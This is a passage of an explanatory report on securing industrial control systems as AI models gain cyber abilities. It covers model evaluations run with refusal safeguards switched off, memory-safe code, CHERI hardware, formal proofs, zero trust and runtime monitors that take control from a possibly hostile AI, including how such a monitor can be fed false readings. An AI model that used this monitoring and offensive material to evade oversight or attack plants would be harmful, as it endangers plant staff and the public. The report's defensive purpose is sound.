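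AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate outside evaluation, found that the model's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Some of the difference may come from the head start, and some may come from different ideas of what counts as hardened.

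The result matters to a plant mainly because attackers can reach its control systems through the office network. The Monterrey attacker already had the office network but failed at the boundary with the control systems. If a model can take over a well-designed office network for $50, more attackers will reach that boundary, and the plant will depend more heavily on the defences there. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

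### Faster old attacks or affordable new ones

Security companies disagree about how AI changes attacks on control systems. Dragos argues that it mainly helps attackers exploit old weaknesses faster. The company has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and it says current models provide no new abilities specific to OT. Forescout expects AI to make rare, low-level attacks on controllers easier, so that "hard to exploit" becomes a weaker reason for leaving a flaw unfixed.

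Both real cases fit Dragos's view. The Siemens scripts rely on weak logins and known flaws, and in Monterrey the AI was guessing passwords. But the Monterrey attacker used models available by February 2026, before AISI saw any model complete Cooling Tower or Zero Energy. A judgement about what those models could do is weak evidence of what the models attackers can use now are able to do.

Forescout's experiment shows that the low-level route is possible with AI, but not yet that it is affordable. Better support for Forescout's forecast comes from outside OT. Forescout notes that in May 2026 Google reported what it believes was the first real attack to use an AI-generated exploit for a previously unknown flaw. Zero Energy also required models to find a route that nobody had planted. Neither case involved a controller. Attackers usually don't have a controller's source code, and a mistake can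 destroy the device.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes the security company Kaspersky's review of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Few of them reached the machinery, and the difference was whether the attacker understood it well enough to break it. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder switched two sets of refrigeration valves to manual and held them open. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

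That attack required knowledge of refrigeration far more than skill with memory errors. If such knowledge is what attackers most often lack, an AI that can supply it is more dangerous than one that can write exploits. The *PLCBench* agents learned part of what they needed by changing a value and watching the process respond. But they worked on small simulated processes with one controller each, while a refinery has thousands of connected valves and sensors. Clumsy experiments there could trip the safety system or alert the staff. They could also cause accidental damage, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected commands.

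Most of the companies in this debate have a commercial interest in it. Dragos concludes that plants need to monitor their control networks, which is its main business, and the Siemens advisory lists its platform among examples of suitable products. Forescout sells network security and Kaspersky sells industrial protection software. Their observations deserve more trust than their forecasts, especially when an observation weakens the case for buying their products, as Forescout's admission about its researcher does. AISI sells no comparable products, and *PLCBench* and *APIOT* come from university teams that don't either.

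Dragos and Forescout differ on which flaws a plant should fix first. For Dragos, exposed controllers and weak passwords come well before buffer overflows. Forescout also wants operators to reduce exposure, but would give higher priority to flaws in widely shared code. If AI takes over adapting an overflow attack to each controller model, a single flaw in shared code such as Nucleus could threaten many more controllers at once.

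### Defenders can find flaws faster than plants can fix them

The same abilities help defenders. By November 2026, AI agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a research review. Confirmation is important because every false report takes up an engineer's time. *SoK* rates the agents as expert at finding flaws. It rates their patches as expert level only when the agents use models that developers share with selected partners, and as competent when they use public models.

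Controllers are a harder case because manufacturers rarely publish their source code, but Forescout's experiment hints that AI might still find new flaws in them. When Forescout first asked Claude to find the known overflow in the WAGO firmware, Claude pointed to a different error, which may be an unreported flaw. Forescout has set it aside for a separate investigation.

For most plants, a more immediate use is firmware triage, working out which known flaws a device contains and which of them matter at that site. An AI can search a firmware file for traces of a component that isn't listed on any label, such as picoTCP, and compare its version with published advisories. It can then help check whether the vulnerable service is switched on. Forescout recommends this use of AI but wants experts to verify safety-critical conclusions because it saw Claude follow many false leads.

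Finding more flaws does not by itself make a plant safer, because staff must also test and install the fixes. Suppose they can handle 40 fixes a year. They can keep up if researchers report 30 relevant flaws a year, but if AI raises that number to 90, 50 flaws remain open after one year and 150 after three. Triage might show that only one in five affects a service that is on, reachable and able to disturb the process, leaving a manageable 18 urgent fixes a year. If AI does the triage and wrongly dismisses 5% of those, it will miss about one dangerous flaw a year, so staff need to check the flaws it dismisses as well as those it flags.

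AI speeds up writing a patch much more than the rest of the patching process. Nozomi Networks, which sells OT monitoring, argues in *How CISOs Should Rethink OT/IoT Cybersecurity Priorities* that the usual advice for office systems, to scan and patch faster, does not fully apply to OT. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, drew up 11 priority actions for the new generation of AI models. Roughly half assume capabilities that most OT sites lack, according to the alliance's *You Can’t Patch a Running Plant*.

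Publishing a fix can temporarily raise the risk. Attackers can compare the old and new firmware to see what changed, and AI speeds up that comparison. A plant that is waiting for its next shutdown to install the update is then exposed to attacks on the flaw that the fix reveals.

A filter in front of a vulnerable device can reduce the risk until the plant can patch it. The "patches" that the *APIOT* agent applied were mostly network rules of this kind. An AI can write such a rule in minutes, and a plant can often install it without stopping the process. The rule still needs testing, because if it also blocks a legitimate command, an operator could be unable to close a valve.

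## Removing memory flaws from code and hardware

Patching one buffer overflow leaves any others in the same firmware unfixed. Developers can prevent memory errors as a class by writing in a language that doesn't permit them, by using a processor that checks every memory access, or by proving mathematically that they cannot occur. All three methods mostly benefit new products. For equipment already in service, manufacturers and plants depend on smaller repairs that remove some flaws and make others harder to exploit.

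### Languages that rule out the error

C doesn't automatically stop a program from copying a 12-byte name into the water tank's 8-byte name field. A program in Rust, a language for the same kind of low-level work, checks each position against the field's length. The ninth character fails the check, so the set point stays at 2,000 mm. The program can then reject the message and carry on, or it can stop, so a bounds check prevents a takeover but not necessarily a crash. CrowdStrike's faulty update might still have crashed millions of computers if Rust code had stopped at the missing 21st value.

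Rust prevents use-after-free errors through ownership, a rule that each piece of memory belongs to one variable. The program releases the memory when that variable goes out of use. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, rejects a program if a borrowed reference could outlast the owner. These checks happen before the program runs, so they don't slow a control cycle. Bounds checks happen while the program runs and take a little time.

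SoS-VO's *NSA & CISA Urge Adoption of Memory‑Safe Languages to Prevent Critical Vulnerabilities* also lists Go, Java, C#, Swift, Python and Ruby as memory-safe. Several of these languages clean up unused memory in the background, which can pause the program at unpredictable moments. A PLC with a 10-millisecond cycle may not tolerate such pauses, though a data historian can. Rust doesn't have them, so it is better suited to controller firmware.

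The best evidence that this works comes from phones. Memory flaws fell from 76% of the vulnerabilities in Google's Android system in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). Their number also fell, to a projected 36 in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts the share below 20% for 2025. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, without replacing all the old code.

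Android contains about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical rate for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. The Rust rate is uncertain because it is based on a single flaw and researchers have had less time to search the newer code. But even if the Rust code contained ten more flaws, its rate would be 2.2 per million, about 450 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

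Google also found that medium and large Rust changes were withdrawn about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. Those figures come from Google's own engineers, many of whom write both languages. A controller manufacturer would first have to train its staff, then test and perhaps recertify the new firmware.

The Android results also depend on phones receiving updates. If a manufacturer switches to Rust for every new controller and a plant replaces one-fifteenth of its controllers each year, two-thirds of the plant's controllers will still run the old code after five years. A manufacturer that still supports older models can shorten the wait by rewriting only the parts that read outside data. Google has done this in Chromium, the basis of its browser, for the code that reads PNG images, web fonts and JSON data. The equivalent parts would be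 the FTP server or Modbus service in a PLC and the image decoder in an inference server.

US policy supports the switch to memory-safe languages. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls them "the most comprehensive mitigation" for memory flaws. The guidance, written with the National Security Agency, uses BadAlloc as one of its cases, according to Eberly's *NSA and CISA Say Memory Safety is Now a National Priority*. BadAlloc was a set of memory-allocation flaws in software for embedded devices, including industrial ones. ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?* quotes the agencies as accepting that other languages sometimes "remain practical necessities", for example in legacy systems and third-party libraries.

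### Where a safe language stops being safe

Some code has to handle raw memory addresses, for instance to control a network chip. Rust allows this only in blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer must do some of the checks the compiler normally does. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or some 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as Google's C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google has found one in all its Rust code. Vander Stoep suggests this is because programmers review these blocks more carefully and many of Rust's checks still apply inside them.

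Programs written in memory-safe languages can still have memory flaws, including programs that provide important security barriers. Virtual machines isolate programs more strongly than containers do, and a program called a virtual machine monitor keeps them apart. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that Anthropic's model had found a flaw in a monitor written in a memory-safe language. The flaw was in an unsafe operation. Monitors cannot avoid such operations because they have to work directly with the hardware. A malicious virtual machine could use the flaw to write outside its permitted area, into the memory of the monitor's process on the host.

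An attacker could easily use this to crash the host, but the model failed to build a working takeover. A crash could still be serious for a plant that runs a supplier's AI in a virtual machine if other important programs share that host.

### Hardware that checks each access

Processors can check memory accesses even when the program is written in C. One method, memory tagging, gives each block of memory a small number, called a tag, and stores the same tag in every pointer (a stored memory address) that may use the block. If a program accesses a block through a pointer with a different tag, the processor reports an error. Arm's version uses a 4-bit tag for every 16 bytes, so the tags take up space equal to about 3% of the memory they protect.

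Four bits allow only 16 tags, so a stray pointer with a random tag passes the check about once in 16 attempts. An attacker who can try ten times has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. The failed attempts may cause crashes that staff can notice, unless the server quietly restarts each time. Google's Pixel phones have offered memory tagging since 2023, and Apple built a form of it into its 2025 iPhones. Arm designed its memory tagging for larger 64-bit processors, so it suits some AI servers and edge devices better than the small chips in many controllers.

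CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the American research institute SRI, instead puts the limits into the pointer itself. CHERIoT Platform (2023), the open-source project that adapts CHERI to small devices, uses a 64-bit pointer plus one extra bit. For the tank's name, stored from address 4,096, it would contain:

| Part of the pointer | Size | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 32 bits | 4,096 |
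| Bounds | 22 bits | 4,096 to 4,103 |
| Permissions | 6 bits | Read and write, but not run as code |
| Type and a spare bit | 4 bits | Ordinary data |
| Validity bit | 1 extra bit | Valid |

When the program copies the 12-byte name, the ninth character would go to address 4,104, which is out of bounds, so the processor stops the program before the set point changes. An attacker cannot simply write a new pointer with wider bounds, because overwriting a pointer with ordinary data clears its validity bit.

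The protection depends on how tightly the compiler sets the bounds. If the name and the set point belong to one 12-byte record, the pointer may cover the whole record, and an overflow from the name into the set point is then not caught. Compilers can set tighter bounds for each field, but this breaks some existing programs. Memory tagging cannot distinguish the two fields if they lie in the same 16-byte block. Rust's check catches the error because it uses the length of the name field.

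CHERIoT doubles the size of a pointer from 4 bytes to 8. A controller with 256 kilobytes of memory and 5,000 pointers would need another 20,000 bytes, or nearly 8% of its memory. Its developers describe "a tiny power and area overhead" (CHERIoT Platform (2024)), which is too vague for a manufacturer to plan with. The main requirement for a PLC is that its slowest control cycle still finishes on time, which the manufacturer has to measure on its own firmware.

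The first CHERIoT chip, ICENI, runs at up to 250 MHz and reached development boards in March 2026, according to CHERIoT Platform's *ICENI on a development board* (2026). The announcement's writer co-founded SCI Semiconductor, which makes the chip for markets including critical infrastructure and vehicles. EEJournal had reported a target of the second half of 2025, so the chip arrived late. CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0* (2025) forecast mass production in 2026 and reported that RISC-V International, which maintains an open processor design, was standardising a common base for CHERI. A standard would make it easier for manufacturers to buy compatible chips from more than one supplier, which matters for products they may support for 20 years.

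SCI Semiconductor (2026) says memory flaws account for about 70% of reported flaws in embedded software and that its CHERI chip eliminates them. Judging by CISA's advisories, the share is probably much lower for industrial products. CHERI also doesn't stop an attacker from sending commands to a controller that accepts them from anyone.

Manufacturers can keep much of their old code, which is a more persuasive advantage for industry. SCI Semiconductor (2026) proposes writing new functions in Rust while isolating proven C and C++ components in hardware-enforced compartments. An old FTP server could then crash without overwriting the control logic. The manufacturer still has to recompile and test the code for a new processor, so a plant gets this protection only when it buys new equipment.

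### Proving that the error cannot happen

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, not just the inputs someone tested. For example, a proof might show that entering a name of any length never changes the set point. A person or an AI writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker examines each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models unusually well because the checker rejects any invalid proof they write.

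Until recently, cost limited formal verification to very small programs. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of 8,700 lines of C, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). If a person-year costs $200,000, that is about $460 per line of code. At that rate, verifying controller firmware with 500,000 lines would cost $230 million. Autexier writes that companies have used formal methods only where failure is extremely expensive or a standard requires them, as IEC 61508 does for electronic safety systems at its higher safety levels.

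AI has reduced the work needed to formally verify software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proof.

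Claude's proofs cover 239 entry points, which are small test programs that feed data into part of a library. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds for single-threaded programs on a modelled RISC-V processor running Linux. Claude also fixed some bugs during this work.

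Comparing a few weeks with 20 person-years exaggerates the progress, because the two projects proved different things. seL4's proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while the 123 libraries could still return wrong answers despite their proofs. A closer comparison is AlphaProof Code, Google DeepMind's system of AI agents, which proved that the code behind the messaging app Signal has several of its intended security properties. According to *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for Signal's unmodified machine code. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

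Both projects examined machine code, the instructions the processor carries out. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) did the same for a complete program on x86, the processor type in most industrial PCs. A proof about machine code does not depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly. Such proofs could eventually help with controllers whose source code has been lost. But a controller runs several tasks at once, responds to interruptions from its hardware and must meet strict deadlines, and the proofs for the 123 libraries did not cover these conditions.

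Proofs can also miss flaws in software they assume is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, reports a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting software for a compression program that other developers had proved correct. Most proofs also assume that memory keeps its contents, so they don't cover Rowhammer.

As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the harder task. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. Suppose a manufacturer proves that the opening of a tank's inlet valve always stays between 0% and 100%. Even if the proof is correct, the tank can overflow, because a fully open valve satisfies the requirement. The specification also needs a rule about the water level, and writing that rule requires someone who understands the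 process.

Many of the flaws that remain are likely to be logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. A proof that a controller never crashes, for example, would not reveal that it lets a guest account change the set point. Each new version of a program needs a new proof, so for now proof is most worthwhile for small programs that have a clear task and rarely change, such as the shutdown logic in a safety controller or the code that reads network messages.

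### Repairs for older code

A manufacturer can make old C code safer without rewriting it by turning on newer compiler options, which add the check values and other defences that many older controllers lack. The allocator, which hands out memory, can also be hardened to place forbidden zones next to larger blocks. Such a zone prevented the one overflow in Android's Rust code from being exploitable. The program crashed when it reached the zone, which helped Google find the error. Hardening uses some memory and slows the program somewhat. It also leaves the flaw in place, so an attacker may still be able to stop the controller.

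Fuzzing finds flaws by feeding a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. It works well for network services and file loaders, though fuzzing firmware usually requires a test device or an emulator. Fuzzing can miss errors that only a very unusual input triggers. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that researchers had fuzzed heavily. To trigger the flaw, a video frame had to be divided into far more parts than real video uses.

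Repairs already lag far behind bug reports in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked 1,900 and confirmed 91%. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports by 22 May 2026, but only 97 fixes (6%) were in place. That was about six weeks after Anthropic announced the model, so more fixes have probably followed. In a plant, AI-written patches face the same delays as other patches.

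### What signed firmware proves

To sign firmware, the manufacturer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The device holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. With signed updates, the device checks a new file's signature before installing it. Secure boot adds a check of the installed firmware at every start, and the device does not run the firmware if even one byte has changed.

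A properly enforced signature check would have rejected the corrupted firmware that intruders loaded onto controllers at Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025. The intruders could still have changed settings or passwords, as attackers did at American water utilities.

A signature shows who released the firmware and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the firmware is free of errors. The Nucleus username overflow was in the manufacturers' genuine code, so a controller with secure boot would have accepted that code. An attacker who uses the flaw changes the program in working memory after the start-up check has passed. Restarting the controller removes the attacker's code from memory but leaves the flaw, so the attacker can use the same message again.

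Old firmware raises a similar problem, because its signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in it. An attacker could install the old version and exploit the flaw, unless the device keeps a version counter and blocks downgrades. Blocking them can cause problems in a plant, where engineers may need the old version if an update disturbs the process. The signing key also has to stay secret for as long as the equipment is in use. If one key signs the firmware of a whole product range, its theft creates a common-cause failure that exposes every product in the range.

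Many older controllers cannot check signatures at start-up because they have no protected place to store the public key. Plant operators can still check a downloaded update against the hash the manufacturer publishes, which detects a tampered download but not firmware that an intruder loads directly onto the controller.

### Knowing what is inside

A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists the pieces of software in a product and their versions. With one, a plant could search for "picoTCP" and find the controllers that contain it, and a factory could check which inference engine is inside its inspection robot. New European rules will require manufacturers to draw up such lists.

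An inventory of software components does not fix flaws by itself, and it can raise false alarms if a product includes a component but never uses the vulnerable part. It also goes out of date with each update. If the manufacturer of old equipment offers no inventory, AI-assisted firmware triage can produce a rough one, though it may miss components that the manufacturer modified or renamed.

### What to do first with equipment that has to stay

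An operator who cannot replace equipment has no direct use for Rust, CHERI or formal proofs. The steps below begin with those that need no shutdown.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. List devices, firmware versions, components and active services | Documented cases: water utilities had no record of some modems |
| 2. Disconnect controllers from the internet and turn off unneeded services | Documented attacks on exposed controllers; turning off a service removes the route to its flaws |
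| 3. Update AI servers, then the most exposed controllers at the next shutdown | Observed speed of attacks on AI servers; the order is a judgement |
| 4. Turn on signature checks where devices support them | One well-documented attack; the ranking is a judgement |
| 5. Require memory-safe code, signed updates and an inventory in new contracts | Measurements from Android; applying them to industry is a judgement |

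AI servers come before controllers in step 3 because a plant can usually restart the servers without stopping the process, and attackers have exploited flaws in such software within hours. The order should change where the AI server controls equipment directly, since an update then needs as much testing as one for a PLC. A safety controller with a known, reachable flaw should come first, even if the plant has to shut down earlier than planned.

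Nobody has measured how many incidents each step prevents in working plants. The Android figures are the strongest available for any of these methods, but they cover phones that get regular updates, and they count vulnerabilities rather than the stoppages and damage that plant operators care about. A manufacturer could provide better evidence by publishing the same figures for two generations of one controller, the older written in C and the newer in Rust.

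## Limiting the damage when an AI component fails

Better code and hardware make faults rarer, but operators should still assume that their AI component will one day be wrong or under an attacker's control. The damage then depends on what a bad output can do before a safeguard that works independently of the AI stops it.

### The joint guidance on AI in control systems

CISA and its partner agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand built their December 2025 guidance on four principles.

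| Principle | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how AI can fail in a plant, settle who is responsible for it from design to maintenance, and train staff to check its output |
| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Ask whether simpler technology would do, protect plant data, make vendors disclose the AI in their products, and plan how it will work with old equipment |
| Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks | Assign responsibilities, include AI in existing security audits, and test it away from the live process first |
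| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Involve people in important decisions, log what goes into and comes out of the AI, and keep a way to run without it |

To illustrate the second principle, the agencies use the hypothetical example of an AI that predicts generator failures. It must give 30 days' warning, and the plant counts it a success if downtime falls by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. A plant that sets such targets before buying an AI has a clear reason to remove one that misses them. NSA (2025), the US signals intelligence agency and one of the partners, summarizes the principle as adding AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

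A plant could follow the agencies' advice to push data out of the control network by having its historian send a copy of its readings to a server in the buffer zone between plant and office, for the AI to read there. The copy still needs protection because attackers can use plant data to plan a more precise physical attack. The agencies rank network and logic diagrams among the most valuable material.

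They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Since people who only approve recommendations tend to stop checking them, staff should learn to test the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a pump. Logs should record the AI under its own identity so investigators can tell its commands from a technician's.

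The failsafe advice is to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or manual operation, and to include steps for bypassing the AI in the emergency procedures. Aramco kept the existing control system at its Fadhili plant when it introduced AI agents, so control can return to that system. A plant that removes its old control program to save on maintenance loses that option.

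The agencies do not suggest values for the thresholds, which depend on the process. Their advice is expert judgement, and they give no measurements of how much it reduces accidents. Companies that sell security products, including Darktrace and Nozomi Networks, contributed to the advice.

### Zero trust where a lockout can be dangerous

A zero-trust network checks each request against the identity and situation of whoever makes it, even when the request comes from a computer already inside the network. Its designers assume that an intruder has already got in. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, adapts this approach to industrial plants. The agencies consider it "neither reasonable nor feasible" to transfer office methods wholesale.

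The predictive-maintenance server only needed to read the historian, but its account could also write to the PLCs. Under zero trust, the plant would let the server read certain values and do nothing else. Permissions can apply to single data points in a controller, so an operator could let a scheduling model change a battery's power set point but not its temperature limit. Many older controllers can't enforce such rules, so a gateway in front of them has to.

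Other office security rules also change in industrial systems, where locking someone out can cause an accident. CISA and its co-authors call emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggest special accounts for it that are short-lived and strictly audited. For control messages, they generally prioritize digital signatures over encryption. A signed command stays readable, so an expired certificate need not halt the process. They also warn that a network scan, which is routine in an office, may knock an old controller offline.

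### What network limits block and what still passes

| Measure | What it blocks | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation with firewalls | Connections that the rules don't allow, such as one from the AI server to an unrelated PLC | Harmful commands over an allowed connection, and movement within a zone |
| One-way gateway | Everything travelling back into the plant, including commands and login attempts | Data leaving the plant, and bad advice that a person carries out |
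| Brokered remote access | Direct logins from outside | An intruder who takes over an approved technician's session |
| Read-only permission | Changes to set points and control programs | Theft of plant data, and attacks on a flaw in the software that enforces the permission |

A one-way gateway is the strongest of these because its hardware has no return path. It might have a light source on the plant side and only a light detector on the other, so no software flaw can send data back to the plant through it.

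An AI in closed-loop control needs to send commands into the control network, but the plant can tightly restrict them. For the 10 MW battery, a small program inside the network could accept one number every 15 minutes, reject it if it exceeds 10 MW in either direction, and drop every other message. A hacked model could still sell all the energy at 3 a.m., but it could not log in to the battery management system and raise the temperature limit.

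Vendors' technicians also need access from outside the plant. The zero trust guide strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened computer that every outside connection must pass through. The technician logs in to the jump host with a second factor, the jump host can record the session, and the plant opens access only for an agreed maintenance period. This setup helps most with old controllers that have no login of their own.

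Many networks are less separate in practice than on their diagrams. Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated and that OT devices often shared a segment with other company equipment (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). The attackers of the Polish heat plant got in through a private mobile network that was supposed to be safe.

John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, objects that advice to segment networks often ignores what old plants are like. Some systems cannot be isolated "without creating serious operational problems", he says in The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). The objection is fair for a 25-year-old pumping station but weaker for a new AI component, because nothing in the plant depends on the AI's connections yet and restricting them on the first day disrupts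 little.

### A simple controller that can take over

A firewall can allow or block a message, but it can't check whether a permitted set point is safe at this moment. A runtime monitor is a small program that does this by checking the state of the process at regular intervals. If the process is approaching its safety limits, the monitor switches control from the AI to a simple controller while there is still time to stay within them. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture, after work by the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues in the 1990s. The AI can be complicated and sometimes wrong because safety depends on the monitor and the simple controller, which are small enough to test thoroughly or even prove correct.

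Suppose the water in a tank must not rise above 100 cm. It is at 90 cm and rising by 4 cm a minute. The monitor checks once a minute, and the inlet valve takes two minutes to close. If the monitor leaves the AI in charge now and steps in at the next check, the water rises for one more minute before the valve starts to close and for up to two minutes while it closes:

90 + 4 × (1 + 2) = 102 cm

The monitor therefore has to switch now, although the level is still 10 cm below the limit. The water then peaks at 98 cm or less. An ordinary cut-off at 95 cm could act too late, because the closing valve may let in another 8 cm.

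The same formula gives 100 − 4 × 3 = 88 cm as the highest level at which the AI may stay in charge. Checking every 15 seconds would raise this limit to 91 cm.

This works only if 4 cm a minute is the fastest the tank can fill. Suppose a fully open valve fills it at 6 cm a minute. With the water at 87 cm and rising at 4 cm a minute, the monitor predicts 99 cm and leaves the AI in control. If the AI then opens the valve fully, the level is 93 cm at the next check and could reach 105 cm before the valve closes. A monitor that guards against a hostile AI has to assume the fastest possible rate, which lowers the switching level to 82 cm and means the plant can rarely use the tank capacity above it.

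The monitor also needs its own level sensor and computer, or an intruder on the AI server could feed it false readings. It should not return control to the AI automatically, because a faulty model would then regain control each time the level dropped. An operator should first find out why the handover happened.

Tanks are an easy case because closing the inlet is safe, at least for a while. A car on a motorway has no single action that is always safe, and stopping in the fast lane may be worse than driving on. In a refinery unit with dozens of interacting temperatures and pressures, engineers can't predict the worst case with one line of arithmetic, so they have to use cautious estimates, which take control away from the AI more often than necessary. A monitor also enforces only the limits that its designers thought of.

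### Multiplying layers of protection

Process engineers estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying how often a dangerous event starts by the chance that each layer of protection fails to stop it. Suppose the control loop, including its AI, starts to overfill a tank 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator misses the alarm or reacts too late in one case out of ten, and the safety instrumented system fails in one out of 100:

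0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows a year, or one in 10,000 years.

If an attacker disables the safety system, its chance of failing becomes 1:

0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 overflows a year, or one in 100 years.

Silencing the operator's alarm instead would raise the figure only to 0.001, so an attacker gains the most by disabling the strongest layer. Even the 0.01 figure assumes that the overfilling starts by accident, so it is too low if the attacker means to cause an overflow. If the attacker opens the valve on purpose, only the operator can prevent the overflow, and the operator fails one time in ten. If the attacker also falsifies the operator's screen, very little protection is left.

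Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the safety system share a level sensor that is stuck 0.5% of the time. The alarm still fails 10% of the time and the safety system 1%. But a stuck sensor disables both at once, which raises the chance that both fail from 0.1% to about 0.55%. The tank then overflows about once in 1,800 years instead of once in 10,000.

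Layers of protection are also not independent if they share a password, network or supplier, and attackers look for such connections. An AI that controls a pump and another that raises the alarm about it do not count as two layers if both run on one server.

### Triton, an attack on the last layer

The 2017 TRITON attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant targeted the plant's safety system. Hart Energy says earlier reports identified the plant as the Petro Rabigh complex on the Red Sea coast. According to the FBI, the attackers used the malware against the plant's Schneider Electric Triconex safety controllers in June and again in August.

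The security company FireEye reported that the attackers had gained remote access to the safety system's engineering workstation and used it to reprogram the controllers (quoted in CircleID, 2017). Some controllers went into a failed safe state, which caused the shutdown that revealed the attack. If the reprogramming had not triggered a shutdown, the plant could have kept running with a safety system that its staff wrongly relied on. In the tank calculation, staff would have assumed a figure of 0.0001 when the actual figure was 0.01 or worse.

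The safety system was nominally a separate layer, but it was connected to the rest through a workstation that outsiders could reach remotely. The attackers had also prepared for this particular equipment. The FBI reports that their malware fitted one controller model and a narrow range of firmware versions. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute, and in March 2022 it unsealed charges against one of the institute's employees (Fortune, 2022).

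The Triconex controller has a mechanical key switch with a "program" position for loading new control logic. A remote attacker cannot turn the switch, even with a stolen password. After the attack, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to remove the key and lock it away, and to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is in the "program" position. It also advised them never to connect a laptop from another network to the safety network without cleaning it first.

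### Running without the AI, or without the control system

If only the AI fails, conventional automation can take over, and the plant may lose little more than some efficiency. If the central control system also fails, staff have to read gauges on site, operate valves by hand and coordinate by radio.

Few industrial sites are sure they could operate manually for long. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of 696 practitioners, 15% said their critical operations could run fully by hand for more than 48 hours, 34% said they could do so partially, and 40% did not know (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). The question was about losing central control, so the answers are little guide to how plants would cope with losing only an AI.

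Forty-eight hours is a lenient test, since many outages last much longer. In 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey, the site or system was down for 8 to 30 days, and in 11% it was down for one to three months. In the previous year's survey, SANS found that almost a fifth of incidents took more than a month to fix.

Senior executives are much more confident. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a separate SANS survey in which all the executives who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT, and 38% expected it to continue indefinitely. However, the two groups answered different questions, and a plant can lose its office network but keep its control system. SANS doesn't give the number of executives surveyed and says only that the sample was smaller.

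These answers are all respondents' opinions of their own sites, and seven security vendors sponsored the research. The most useful result may be that 40% did not know, because their sites can find out by running a drill. A plant could switch off its AI for one shift, then run one section without the central screens, and record how long each task takes and whether there are enough people to do it.

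The zero trust guide recommends testing response plans at least once a year, while SANS recommends quarterly exercises led by engineers. Many exercises leave out the people who would operate the equipment during an incident. According to the executives, only 58% of programmes require plant managers and front-line operators to attend, compared with 83% for office IT security.

Among organisations that test every year and include control systems in their continuity plans, 46% expect to restore their most important site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. The difference may reflect bigger budgets as much as practice, and nobody has checked the estimates against real recoveries.

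### Backups, spares and staged updates

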